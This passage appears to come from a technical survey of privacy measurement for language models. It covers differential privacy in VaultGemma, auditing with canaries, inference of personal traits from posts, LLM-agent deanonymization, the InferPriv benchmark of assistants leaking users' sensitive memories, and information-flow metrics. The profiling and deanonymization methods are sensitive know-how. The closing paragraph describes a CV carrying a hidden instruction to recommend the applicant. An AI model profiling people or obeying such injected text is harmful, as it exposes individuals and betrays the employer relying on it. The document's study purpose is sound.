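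The training data contains 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above one divided by the number of sequences. On its own, a δ of this size would allow a process that publishes one or two whole sequences. Training with clipped gradients and noise does not fail in this way, so the size of ε and the choice of unit matter more.

The unit of protection is a serious limitation because the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed a document fewer than three times. By group privacy, seven copies have a combined ε of 14. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially has not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They say that protecting each user would be better where developers can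 tell which data belongs to whom.

Privacy also reduced the model's abilities. These are its scores on three standard tests, alongside those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and of GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
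| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to other improvements in Gemma 3, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 design.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they had models write encyclopedia articles. On scientific topics, an automated checker marked 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims as correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is larger, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was released before any of the source articles existed.

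It takes less compute to use differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model on sensitive data, but this leaves the original training data unprotected. If the model had already memorized Marsh's letter from the web, private fine-tuning on hospital records would not remove it. The model may also learn little from the fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI products and then had it write about them. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With ε at 8, the figure was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% for the original model, which had not been trained on the articles.

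Google tested VaultGemma for memorization with about a million training passages. Given the first 50 tokens of each, the model never reproduced the next 50, even allowing for changes to up to 10% of them. Earlier Gemma models reproduced training text at detectable rates. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page describes differential privacy as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples".

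That description is too broad for repeated text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because five copies already have a combined ε of 10.

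The 7.6% is an uncertain estimate of memorization. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so the Pile is only a stand-in, and Diwan and colleagues did not run the test on comparable unseen passages. They also asked the model for contact details using common first names, and 2 of 200 outputs contained details that matched real people, which they acknowledge does not prove memorization.

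### Auditing the guarantee

A proof of differential privacy applies to the algorithm on paper, and the software may not match it. A programmer might clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, as ordinary training often does, which would barely limit one record's influence. The programmer could also add too little noise. Or the developer might calculate ε as if the software drew random batches when it actually works through the data in order. In all these cases, training would run normally and the developer would report an ε that was too low.

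An audit looks for such faults by turning the bound on membership tests around:

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

Suppose a developer claims that ε is 2. To test this, an auditor writes an unusual text, known as a canary, and trains 1,000 small models with it and 1,000 without it. A membership test flags the canary in 300 of the first group and 10 of the second, for a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates suggest that ε is at least ln(30/1), or about 3.4. To allow for chance, the auditor recalculates with the lowest plausible true-positive rate, 27%, and the highest plausible false-positive rate, 1.8%. The lower bound falls to about 2.7, which is still above 2, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the claim is false.

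An audit cannot confirm a claimed ε, because it gives only a lower bound. If the same test had given a lower bound of 0.5, the true ε might be 0.5, or it might be 20 and the test too weak to detect it. The number of models also limits how high the bound can be. Even a perfect test on 1,000 models of each kind could not establish that ε is above about 5.6, because the true false-positive rate could still plausibly be 0.4% even if the test produced no false positives.

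Training thousands of large language models for an audit is impractical, so an auditor can instead put many canaries into a single training run, choosing at random which to include, much as Banaei and colleagues did with their document pairs. The statistics have to account for the fact that canaries in the same run can affect each other. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library that can compute auditing measures at every training step, which can reveal a fault before the developer has paid for the whole run. Google used parts of the library to train VaultGemma.

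Canaries should match the unit and the number of copies that matter. An audit with a canary that appears once tests the guarantee for a single sequence. To test the protection for a letter that seven websites have copied, the auditor has to insert seven copies of the canary and compare the result with the ε for a group of seven.

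## Measuring what can be inferred about a person

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect a model, but the model can still help someone infer facts about a person from evidence outside its training data.

An output can expose a personal fact in two ways. Attribute disclosure is an output that states a sensitive fact about a person. Inferential leakage is an output that lets an observer work out a sensitive fact it does not state. Before measuring either, an auditor has to establish where the information came from, because three quite different cases can end with a stranger knowing Helen Marsh's diagnosis:

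| Case | Example | Source of the information | Would removing one training record prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A stranger asks a model about Marsh's health, and it answers that she has type 1 diabetes | Training data | Yes, if no other record reveals the diagnosis |
| Deduction | A stranger pastes in Marsh's posts and asks what illness the writer has | The posts, plus general knowledge from many training documents | No |
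| Clues in a reply | Marsh's assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies | Her stored files or memories | No, but deleting the stored entries would |

### Facts recalled from training data

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, treats a link between a person, a property and a value as personal data in a model if the model has learned the link well enough for someone to recover it. A model trained on the clinic letter could learn the link (Helen Marsh, diagnosis, type 1 diabetes). The definition doesn't depend on wording, so a paraphrase counts as much as a copy.

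As in other tests of learned facts, the auditor needs a control, because a model can guess that Helen is a woman from her name alone. Here the control is a set of invented people with similar names. Models also often give wrong values. Staufer notes that they may make up attributes when the prompt does little to identify the person, and a model could also confuse two people called Helen Marsh.

### Traits deduced from supplied text

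Language models can infer personal details that people never state. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of this ability, GPT-4 deduced that someone lived in Melbourne from an online complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute, a manoeuvre that is a speciality of the city. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles, labelled eight traits by hand, including age, income and location, and asked nine models to infer these traits from the comments. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. The researchers found that the models had memorized only a few common links and quotations from the comments, so recall does not explain the result.

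The 85.5% covers only the 1,066 labels of which the human labellers were at least "quite certain", or about two traits per profile. It therefore measures how often GPT-4 matched a person who had already worked out the answer, and does not show how often it could identify any given trait of any given user.

Removing explicit identifiers only partly prevented inference. After a commercial tool deleted the places, dates, ages and organizations it detected, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The text still contained clues such as regional slang and local habits.

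Scores for newer models are hard to compare with GPT-4's because Staab and colleagues did not release the real profiles. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on two sets of Reddit-style text, where it inferred 65.0% and 60.7% of attributes. After they rewrote the texts to hide clues, the rates fell to 35.3% and 41.0%, but the model still got the writer's gender right in 73% and 78% of cases. We can't tell how much of that is leakage without knowing how often a guess made without the text would be right.

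*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) has better evidence of people's true traits, because participants reported their own age group, gender and country. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users described themselves, and had Llama 3.3 70B infer the three traits from the rest. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and is 1 for a perfect result. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, well above the scores from always giving the most common answer. Country was probably easiest partly because the language of a message is a clue, since a history written in Portuguese almost certainly belongs to the Brazilian group.

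The errors followed stereotypes. Llama classified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A leakage score gives no weight to wrong guesses, but an advertiser or employer may act on them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six newer frontier models also misjudged authors' ages, with poorly calibrated confidence, although it used only three texts.

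Counting correct guesses also treats a vague answer like an exact one. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, propose a Privacy Exposure Score that gives each leaked trait *j* a specificity *g* between 0 and 1 and a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5:

score = sum of (*g<sub>j</sub>* × *s<sub>j</sub>*) / sum of *s<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose Marsh's posts reveal her diagnosis, with a sensitivity of 5, and her home town, with a sensitivity of 2. A model that names the town exactly but infers only "some form of diabetes" might get a specificity of 1 for the town and 0.5 for the illness. Its exposure score is (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 2) / 7, or 0.64, although simple accuracy would be 100%. The two measures can rank systems differently. When Peng and colleagues removed the step in which their system checks its evidence, accuracy rose but the exposure score fell. The score does not subtract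 a baseline, so a lucky guess counts as much as a deduction.

An auditor can test whether particular posts gave a trait away by deleting them and repeating the inference. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiling system built on GPT-4o that cites the posts behind each guess. On the real Reddit histories of 208 users, it inferred age and sex correctly 84.6% of the time, typically citing about 3% of a user's posts. The cited posts alone were enough for a correct inference in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Deleting the cited posts reduced the success rate much more than deleting random ones. Marsh could therefore protect herself considerably by editing a few posts, but if she deletes only one, another may still contain the same clue.

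Some defences lower models' measured accuracy at inferring personal attributes without removing the clues from the text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) cut open models' accuracy from around 50% to below 5% by rewriting the text and adding a string of tokens that makes the model refuse to answer (*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*). The added string would not stop a human reader from using any clues left after the rewriting.

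Studies also differ in whether they count facts that users stated openly. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) counted only attributes that the user had disclosed in the conversation. A single conversation exposed an average of 8.5 of 21 personal attributes when the model had three tries, but this provides little evidence of how well a model can infer what users leave unsaid.

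### Clues in an assistant's reply

An assistant can give away a trait when nobody is trying to find it out. To measure this, Huang and colleagues built the InferPriv benchmark (October 2026), the source of the hotel example. It works as follows:

1. Invent ten users and give each 27 stored memories about their background, preferences and everyday activities.
2. Add three records that point to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Islam or financial distress. One record is a tax document listing insulin and glucose monitoring.
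3. Give the assistant one of ten routine requests, such as a message from a coordinator who is booking a conference hotel, and sample five replies.
4. Show each reply to a simulated recipient, the model GPT-5.6-Luna, which makes up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.
5. Repeat the test without the three sensitive records, as a control.

Excluding implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, leaves 950 instances. The leakage scores also exclude the few tasks that an assistant could not complete properly without the sensitive records, which leaves 98 of the 100 attribute-task pairs.

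A reply directly discloses an attribute if it contains a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetes" or "T1D". The benchmark calculates inferential leakage as a difference:

leakage = share of cases where the recipient guesses the attribute from any of five replies − the same share in the control

Huang and colleagues tested five models with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the assistant not to overshare sensitive information. The figures for inference allow three guesses:

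| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt nearly eliminated direct disclosure in three of the models, but many of their replies still revealed the attribute indirectly. A test that searched only for the name of the condition would have passed GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash outright. The prompt made replies only slightly less useful, lowering the share that met all the task's essential needs by at most 2.3 percentage points.

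The control matters because a recipient can name an attribute that the reply does not reveal, either by luck or from an unrelated memory. For instance, a user who avoids beef and lamb might ask for a meal that makes the recipient think of a religion. If the recipient names Judaism in 12% of cases with the relevant records and 4% without them, the records account for only 8 percentage points.

In one of the paper's examples, a coordinator asks Paula Phillips, an invented user with diabetes, whether the hotel should know about any special accommodations. GPT-6.1-Sol, using the ordinary prompt, requests "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin", and the recipient's first guess is diabetes. In the control, where the diabetes records are missing, the recipient guesses only that she is vegetarian.

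The same example shows a weakness in the categories. "Insulin" is not on the list of words for diabetes, so the benchmark counts this reply as inferential leakage, though most people would say that it discloses the condition. Other clues that Huang and colleagues list, such as observing Shabbat or needing a halal meal, are nearly as explicit. Part of the gap between the "named" and "inferred" columns therefore comes from a narrow word list. The information leaked either way, but a "named" rate of zero does not mean that only subtle hints remain.

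The figures also describe a bad case for the user, because one revealing reply out of five is enough to count as a leak. If each leaking case had only one such reply, the rate for a single message from GPT-6.1-Sol would be about 5%, not 25.2%. The true single-message rate is probably between the two.

Giving GPT-6.1-Sol more time to reason under the privacy prompt did not consistently reduce leakage. Removing the name of the condition from the stored records made almost no difference, with the recipient's first guess correct in 20.6% of cases, down from 21.0%. A list of insulin and glucose monitors was enough for the assistant to start making arrangements for a diabetic. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding sensitive memories that a task does not need, or having a second model edit the reply before the assistant sends it.

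### What simulated recipients and invented users cannot show

The benchmark could overstate or understate what people would infer. GPT-5.6-Luna was told to look for private attributes, while a busy hotel clerk may not think about the guest's health at all. But a colleague who has seen Marsh leave meetings to check her blood sugar could learn more from the same message. The simulated recipient was also given only the reply, although the formal definition of the score includes the incoming message, which a real recipient would have because they usually wrote it.

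Research on human readers does not yet fill this gap. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked 240 Americans which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. When participants rewrote texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. These results show that users are poor judges of what their writing reveals, which is a good reason not to rely on them to check an assistant's drafts. But the participants predicted what a model could infer rather than making the inferences themselves, so the study does not measure how much a human recipient would learn.

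The control is cleaner with invented users than it would be with real ones, because Huang and colleagues wrote the everyday memories to be independent of every sensitive attribute. A real Muslim user's restaurant bookings, calendar and shopping would all carry traces of religion, so deleting three records would still leave evidence of it. A real user's memory could also hold hundreds of entries, with far less than a tenth of them sensitive. The benchmark can compare models on the same cases, but it cannot estimate how many real people's conditions leak each day.

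The leakage score also doesn't show how strongly a recipient should believe a guess. Suppose a recipient guesses diabetes for 26% of users with type 1 diabetes and 1% of everyone else, a difference of 25 points. At the prevalence of 0.6% used earlier, a guess of diabetes would be right about 14% of the time. If the rates were 25.1% and 0.1%, the difference would be the same, but the guess would be right about 60% of the time. An auditor should therefore publish both rates as well as the difference.

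### Judging a flow by its setting

Huang and colleagues count an inference as a violation whenever the task did not require the sensitive records. Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is judged by the norms of its setting. According to Mireshghallah and Li, those norms depend on the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it is passed on.

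In the clinic letter, a doctor sends Marsh's diagnosis to Dr Amin, in confidence, for Marsh's treatment, which is an appropriate flow of information. If the clinic sent the same letter to Marsh's employer, only the recipient and the purpose would change, but this would be a serious breach. A measure based only on inference does not distinguish between the two cases. If Dr Amin and the employer both start with a prior of 0.6% for the diagnosis, the letter brings both close to certainty, so the measured leakage is identical.

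Contextual integrity has the opposite limitation, because it can identify a wrong flow but can't measure how much the recipient learned. The hotel clerk who reaches a posterior of 27% knows much less than the employer with the letter. An auditor comparing two assistants needs the norms to decide which leaks to count and the inference measure to determine how large they are.

Someone has to write those norms down, and reasonable people will disagree about them. In the Paula Phillips case, none of her memories included a need for a refrigerator, so InferPriv treated the request as unnecessary. But the coordinator had asked about accommodations, and many people who travel with insulin would want their assistant to mention it. Huang and colleagues answer that an assistant can ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying what it is for. That would satisfy most travellers, but the assistant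 would still have to guess what each user would rather keep private.

Shen and colleagues applied a version of this idea in a method that identifies why someone wrote a text, then uses a table of rules to decide how much it may reveal about each attribute in that setting. A nurse giving advice about night shifts, for example, might need to keep her occupation in the text but not her town. On one dataset, the method left 41.0% of attributes inferable, compared with 33.4% for a rival that rewrites text in response to a model's guesses. It also preserved more of the text's usefulness, scoring 0.923 out of 1 against the rival's 0.721. The rival does better if only inference is measured, even though it may have hidden some attributes the writer meant to share.

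### Is deduction from public clues leakage?

Researchers disagree about cases like the stranger whose chatbot spotted a glucose monitor in Marsh's public photographs.

One can argue that this isn't leakage, because the stranger already had the photographs and a patient person who knew about diabetes could have reached the same conclusion. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that people could profile others from their posts before language models existed. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize. If every such deduction were a leak, a model would also count as leakier each time it learned more about medicine or geography.

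Mireshghallah and Li take the other side. They argue that models give people with little technical skill a power of surveillance that used to require expertise, and that researchers have neglected it. As an example, they cite a craze in April 2025 in which ChatGPT users uploaded photos of dim bars and street corners and often got the correct location. Their count of 1,322 papers breaks down as follows:

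| Type of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of whole chats through providers | 43.6% |
| Deduction of traits from supplied data | 5.8% |
| Leaks from an assistant's context | 2.0% |
| Gathering of scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The last row amounts to about three papers. The imbalance is too large to be a classification error, since GPT-4.1, which sorted the papers, agreed with a human on 96% of a sample of 50. But the categories are broad, and the first includes differential privacy, methods for making models forget data, and model theft, as well as verbatim copying. The survey also covers only eight conferences on machine learning, language processing and security, which leaves out much research on how people use technology. More importantly, a count of papers measures research activity rather than harm, so it supports the claim that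 deduction has been neglected better than the claim that it is the greater danger.

The two sides mostly disagree about the baseline. A model's deduction from public clues adds little to what a skilled investigator *could* find out, but it may add a great deal to what a particular observer *would* have found out with the time and money available. Staab and colleagues needed about 112 hours to label their 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each. At that pace, one person would need more than 100 working years to label a million profiles. They estimate that a model does the work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

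Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify anonymized users of the forum Hacker News. They took 338 users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The success rate would be lower for most pseudonymous users, because people who openly link their accounts are easier to find than people trying to hide.

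In a separate test that linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, Lermen and colleagues compared their method with an older automated technique. When both were set so that 99% of the matches they reported were correct, the older technique found 0.1% of the true matches and the new one found 45.1%. Nearly all of that ability is new compared with earlier software, but much less of it may be new compared with what an investigator could do with several hours to spend on one person.

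The effort-based baseline is better for most people, whose privacy depended on nobody spending hours on their posts. It is less suitable for someone whom a determined stalker or a government already wants to find. An auditor can make the choice of baseline explicit by giving two groups of investigators the same fixed budget, letting only one group use the model, and comparing how many traits each group gets right.

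## Counting leakage in bits: quantitative information flow

Quantitative information flow is a theory for measuring how much an output improves an observer's guess at a secret. Computer security researchers developed it because most useful systems leak something. A login page that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else, but it leaks far less than a page that prints the password. In *Quantitative Information Flow*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010) compare the two for a secret with four equally likely values. One response from the login page doubles an observer's average chance of naming the password, from 25% to 50%, a leak of one bit. Printing the password doubles the chance twice, from 25% to 100%, a leak of two bits.

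### The channel

The theory starts from a channel, a table that gives the probability of each output for each possible secret. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's users have some type of diabetes. When the assistant books a hotel, it asks for a fridge for 80% of users with diabetes and for 5% of everyone else. For 1,000 users, the channel produces these results:

| | Asks for a fridge | Does not ask |
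|---|---|---|
| 100 users with diabetes | 80% (80 users) | 20% (20 users) |
| 900 other users | 5% (45 users) | 95% (855 users) |

The percentages in the table describe the assistant. The 10% is the observer's prior, and another observer could have a different prior for the same channel. A hotel clerk who receives a fridge request should raise the probability of diabetes from 10% to 80 out of 125, or 64%, and should lower it to 20 out of 875, or 2.3%, if the booking comes without a fridge request.

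### Guessing right in one try

Vulnerability is the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. For a prior π and a channel *C*, the prior and posterior vulnerabilities are:

V(π) = the largest π(*x*) over all secrets *x*

V(π, *C*) = sum over outputs *y* of the largest π(*x*) × *C*(*x*, *y*)

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the vulnerability after seeing the messages divided by the vulnerability before. A clerk who has seen no messages does best by guessing "no diabetes" every time, and is right for 900 of the 1,000 users. With the messages, the clerk guesses "diabetes" for the 125 users whose assistants ask for a fridge and is right for 80 of them. The clerk guesses "no diabetes" for the other 875 and is right for 855. Vulnerability rises from 0.900 to 0.935, so the leakage is log<sub>2</sub>(0.935/0.900), or 0.055 bits.

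That figure is tiny because a guess of "no" was already very likely to be right. With rarer conditions it can fall to exactly zero. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give an example in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* of a test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability from 0.8% to about 9%. The best single guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage is zero. It would also be zero in the earlier hotel clerk example, where the probability rose from 0.6% to 27%.

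### Average uncertainty

Mutual information measures the average fall in the observer's uncertainty instead. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy:

H(π) = −sum over *x* of π(*x*) × log<sub>2</sub> π(*x*)

mutual information = H(prior) − average H(posterior)

The clerk starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each guest and ends with an average of 0.26, so the mutual information is 0.21 bits. The reduction comes entirely from the 875 guests who didn't request a fridge, whose messages revealed least about any illness. Their uncertainty falls to 0.16 bits because the clerk is now almost sure that they don't have diabetes. For the 125 who did request one, uncertainty rises to 0.94 bits because a 64% chance of diabetes is closer to even than a 10% chance.

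Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats a well-known objection to mutual information. If a system reveals an entire cryptographic key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing, seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains on average. The system looks fairly secure by this measure, even though an attacker has a one-in-eight chance of getting the key. Averages are useful to engineers who send many messages over a noisy line, but an attacker may need only one output.

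### The most revealing output

*Pointwise maximal leakage* avoids this averaging by scoring one output at a time. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) introduced the measure, which for a table like this one equals:

leakage of output *y* = log [largest *C*(*x*, *y*) / overall probability of *y*]

For the fridge request, the ratio is 0.80/0.125 = 6.4, or 2.7 bits. This matches the rise in the probability of diabetes from 10% to 64%. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that average measures can severely underestimate the risk from rare but revealing outputs, which is the reason for scoring each output separately.

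The table also has a local epsilon, which applies the ratio from differential privacy to one user's secret instead of one training record. The largest ratio between two entries in the same column is 0.80/0.05, or 16, so the local epsilon is ln 16, or about 2.77. No message can multiply the odds of diabetes by more than 16, whatever the clerk believed beforehand. A factor of 16 raises a 10% prior to 64%, but a 0.6% prior to only 9%.

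Local epsilon does not depend on how often the revealing output occurs. If the assistant asked for a fridge for 0.8% of users with diabetes and 0.05% of others, the ratio would still be 16, but the request would expose a hundredth as many people. An auditor should therefore report the ratio together with the share of users whose messages contain the request, here one in eight.

### Putting a value on each guess

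All these measures treat "diabetes" and "no diabetes" as equally useful things to learn. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage, which lets the evaluator say what each guess is worth. A gain function *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the observer's reward for guess *w* when the secret is *x*. Vulnerability then becomes the best expected reward:

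V<sub>g</sub>(π) = the largest value, over guesses *w*, of the sum over *x* of π(*x*) × *g*(*w*, *x*)

V<sub>g</sub>(π, *C*) = sum over *y* of the largest value, over *w*, of the sum over *x* of π(*x*) × *C*(*x*, *y*) × *g*(*w*, *x*)

The g-leakage is again the logarithm of a ratio, here the attacker's best expected reward after seeing the output divided by the best expected reward before seeing it. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can give partial credit for guessing "some form of diabetes" when the secret is type 1, or allow three guesses, as InferPriv does.

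Gain functions can also penalize mistakes. Suppose an employer wants to identify staff with diabetes. The employer gains 1 point for each correct accusation, loses 1 for each wrong one and gets 0 for staying silent. Without the messages, accusing all 1,000 users would gain 100 points and lose 900, so the employer does best by staying silent. With the messages, the employer accuses the 125 users whose assistants asked for a fridge and gains a net 35 points, or 0.035 per user.

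If each wrong accusation costs 2 points, the same plan earns 80 and loses 90, so the employer stays silent and the measured leakage is zero. The break-even penalty is 80/45, or about 1.8 points. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, so an auditor can get a measurement of zero by assuming a cautious observer. Someone protecting users should also test a reckless one. This gain function counts only the employer's losses, so it leaves out the harm to the 45 people whom the employer wrongly accuses.

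With penalties, the evaluator has to subtract rather than divide. The employer's expected reward rises from zero to 0.035, so the ratio is undefined. Alvim and colleagues call the difference additive leakage and recommend it when gains represent money. It also helps with very small probabilities. Their example is a program that holds 1,000 users' random 10-bit passwords and reveals one of them. An observer's chance of guessing the whole list rises from 2<sup>−10,000</sup> to 2<sup>−9,990</sup>, and the chance of guessing a single password, no matter whose, rises from 2<sup>−10</sup> to 1. Both improvements are 10 bits when measured as ratios, but only the second makes a practical difference.

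### A limit for every prior and every reward

An auditor rarely knows what observers believe or want. Min-capacity gets around this by taking the highest min-entropy leakage over all priors, which has a simple formula:

min-capacity = log<sub>2</sub> of the sum, over outputs *y*, of the largest *C*(*x*, *y*)

For the fridge channel, the largest entries in the two columns are 0.80 and 0.95. They add up to 1.75, so the min-capacity is 0.81 bits. The leakage equals this maximum when the observer has an even prior, because the chance of a correct guess then rises from 50% to 87.5%.

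The Miracle Theorem extends this limit to rewards: for every prior and every non-negative gain function, g-leakage is at most the min-capacity. If no gain is negative, replacing every entry in a column with the column's largest entry cannot lower the observer's best expected reward from that output. After the replacement, that reward equals the largest entry times the reward the observer could expect with no output. Adding these rewards across the columns gives 1.75 times the reward expected with no output, so the observer's actual expected reward is at most that.

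An auditor who knows the channel can therefore promise that no observer's expected reward will grow by more than 75%. Some observers reach that limit. For example, if identifying a person with diabetes is worth nine times as much as identifying a person without it, the expected reward rises from 0.100 to 0.175.

The guarantee covers the average over outputs, so it doesn't contradict the 6.4-fold rise after a fridge request. It fails when gains can be negative. If the employer loses 1 point for a wrong accusation and gets 0.01 points for staying silent, the expected reward rises more than fourfold, from 0.01 to about 0.044.

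The limit also applies to related secrets. Suppose the message depends on a relative's inherited risk of diabetes only through the user's own diabetes. An observer who knows how the two are linked can learn something about the relative from the message, a kind of disclosure that Dwork proved impossible to rule out. Alvim and colleagues showed that the channel's capacity still limits the gain, and Mestel found an exact formula for the largest possible gain.

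### Why language models are hard cases

The fridge channel has two outputs, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 10<sup>225</sup> different 50-token replies, so nobody can write out its table. Exact leakage is hard to compute even for much simpler systems. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that deciding which of two small programs leaks more is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, even if the programs have no loops.

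Auditors can make the table manageable by grouping replies, as the fridge example does, but grouping can only lower the measured leakage, never raise it. A request for "a fridge that holds a steady temperature" reveals more than a request for "a fridge for drinks", but the two-column table counts them as the same output. A figure calculated from grouped replies is therefore a lower limit on what the full text reveals.

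Min-capacity removes the need for a prior on how common diabetes is, but the entries in the channel still depend on everything else the assistant has read. The 80% might fall to 40% for users who mostly book day trips, or change when the developer updates the model. An auditor who tests one set of invented users therefore measures the channel only for those users and that version of the model.

Leakage also accumulates across messages. If two independent messages both ask for a fridge, the probability of diabetes rises to 97%. Real messages about one person are rarely independent. Someone who needs a fridge for another medicine will need it on every trip, so the second request usually adds less. In *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) derive limits on leakage for systems that combine several channels, but they assume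 that the channels operate independently once the secret is fixed, whereas each reply in a chat depends on the earlier ones.

An observer can also choose each question based on the last answer. For simple deterministic systems, Mestel proved that the total leak grows either in proportion to the length of the exchange or far more slowly, and found an efficient way to tell which. He left systems with random behaviour, including any model that samples its replies, as an open problem.

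### Estimating leakage from samples

When auditors can't calculate a channel, they estimate it by running the system many times with known secrets. The simplest method counts how often each output occurs with each secret. *F-BLEAU* (2019) names two tools that work this way, leakiEst and LeakWatch. Kawamoto and colleagues warn that this method needs a huge number of runs when there are many possible outputs.

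Counting overstates leakage when there are too few runs. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 replies, half of them to users with diabetes, and the replies have nothing to do with the disease. If no two replies are identical, each one appears with only one secret, so the table seems to identify every user correctly. The estimated leakage is then one bit, although the true leakage is zero. If the auditor sorts the replies into 100 groups, the estimated mutual information falls to about 0.07 bits on average, which is still a third of the true figure for the fridge channel.

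The usual remedy is to train a classifier on some of the replies and score it on others. *F-BLEAU* also discusses nearest-neighbour methods, which can learn from similar outputs and don't need identical ones. If the classifier is weak, its score on unseen replies underestimates the leakage. Repeating the whole procedure with the secrets shuffled among the replies shows how much leakage the method finds when none exists.

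### Applications to language models

Fairoze and colleagues used trained classifiers to measure how much harmless-looking replies reveal about numbers that models were told to protect. A random two-digit number starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and they report how much remains once the classifier has processed the replies. Under the most revealing conditions, 0.54 bits remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the classifiers recovered every test number from both models. Some uncertainty remains whenever a classifier gives the correct number a probability below 100%, even if it always ranks that number first, so these bit counts understate the leak.

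The reader's skill mattered here too. For 15 yes-or-no facts in Opus 4.6's stored memories, a general language model judging the text detected 8.2% of the true ones, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. A classifier trained on Opus's own replies detected 14.0% at the same false-positive rate. Adaptive questions raised recovery of four-digit numbers from 44% to 82% for Opus but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini.

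Other researchers calculate a limit instead of training an observer. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) slightly alter the internal representation of one part of a prompt and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. Computing mutual information exactly is infeasible, so they use a simpler approximation and prove that it does not undercount the flow from sufficiently small changes. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. The method estimates that 82 bits flow into the recommendation from that instruction and 27 bits from the employer's own criteria.

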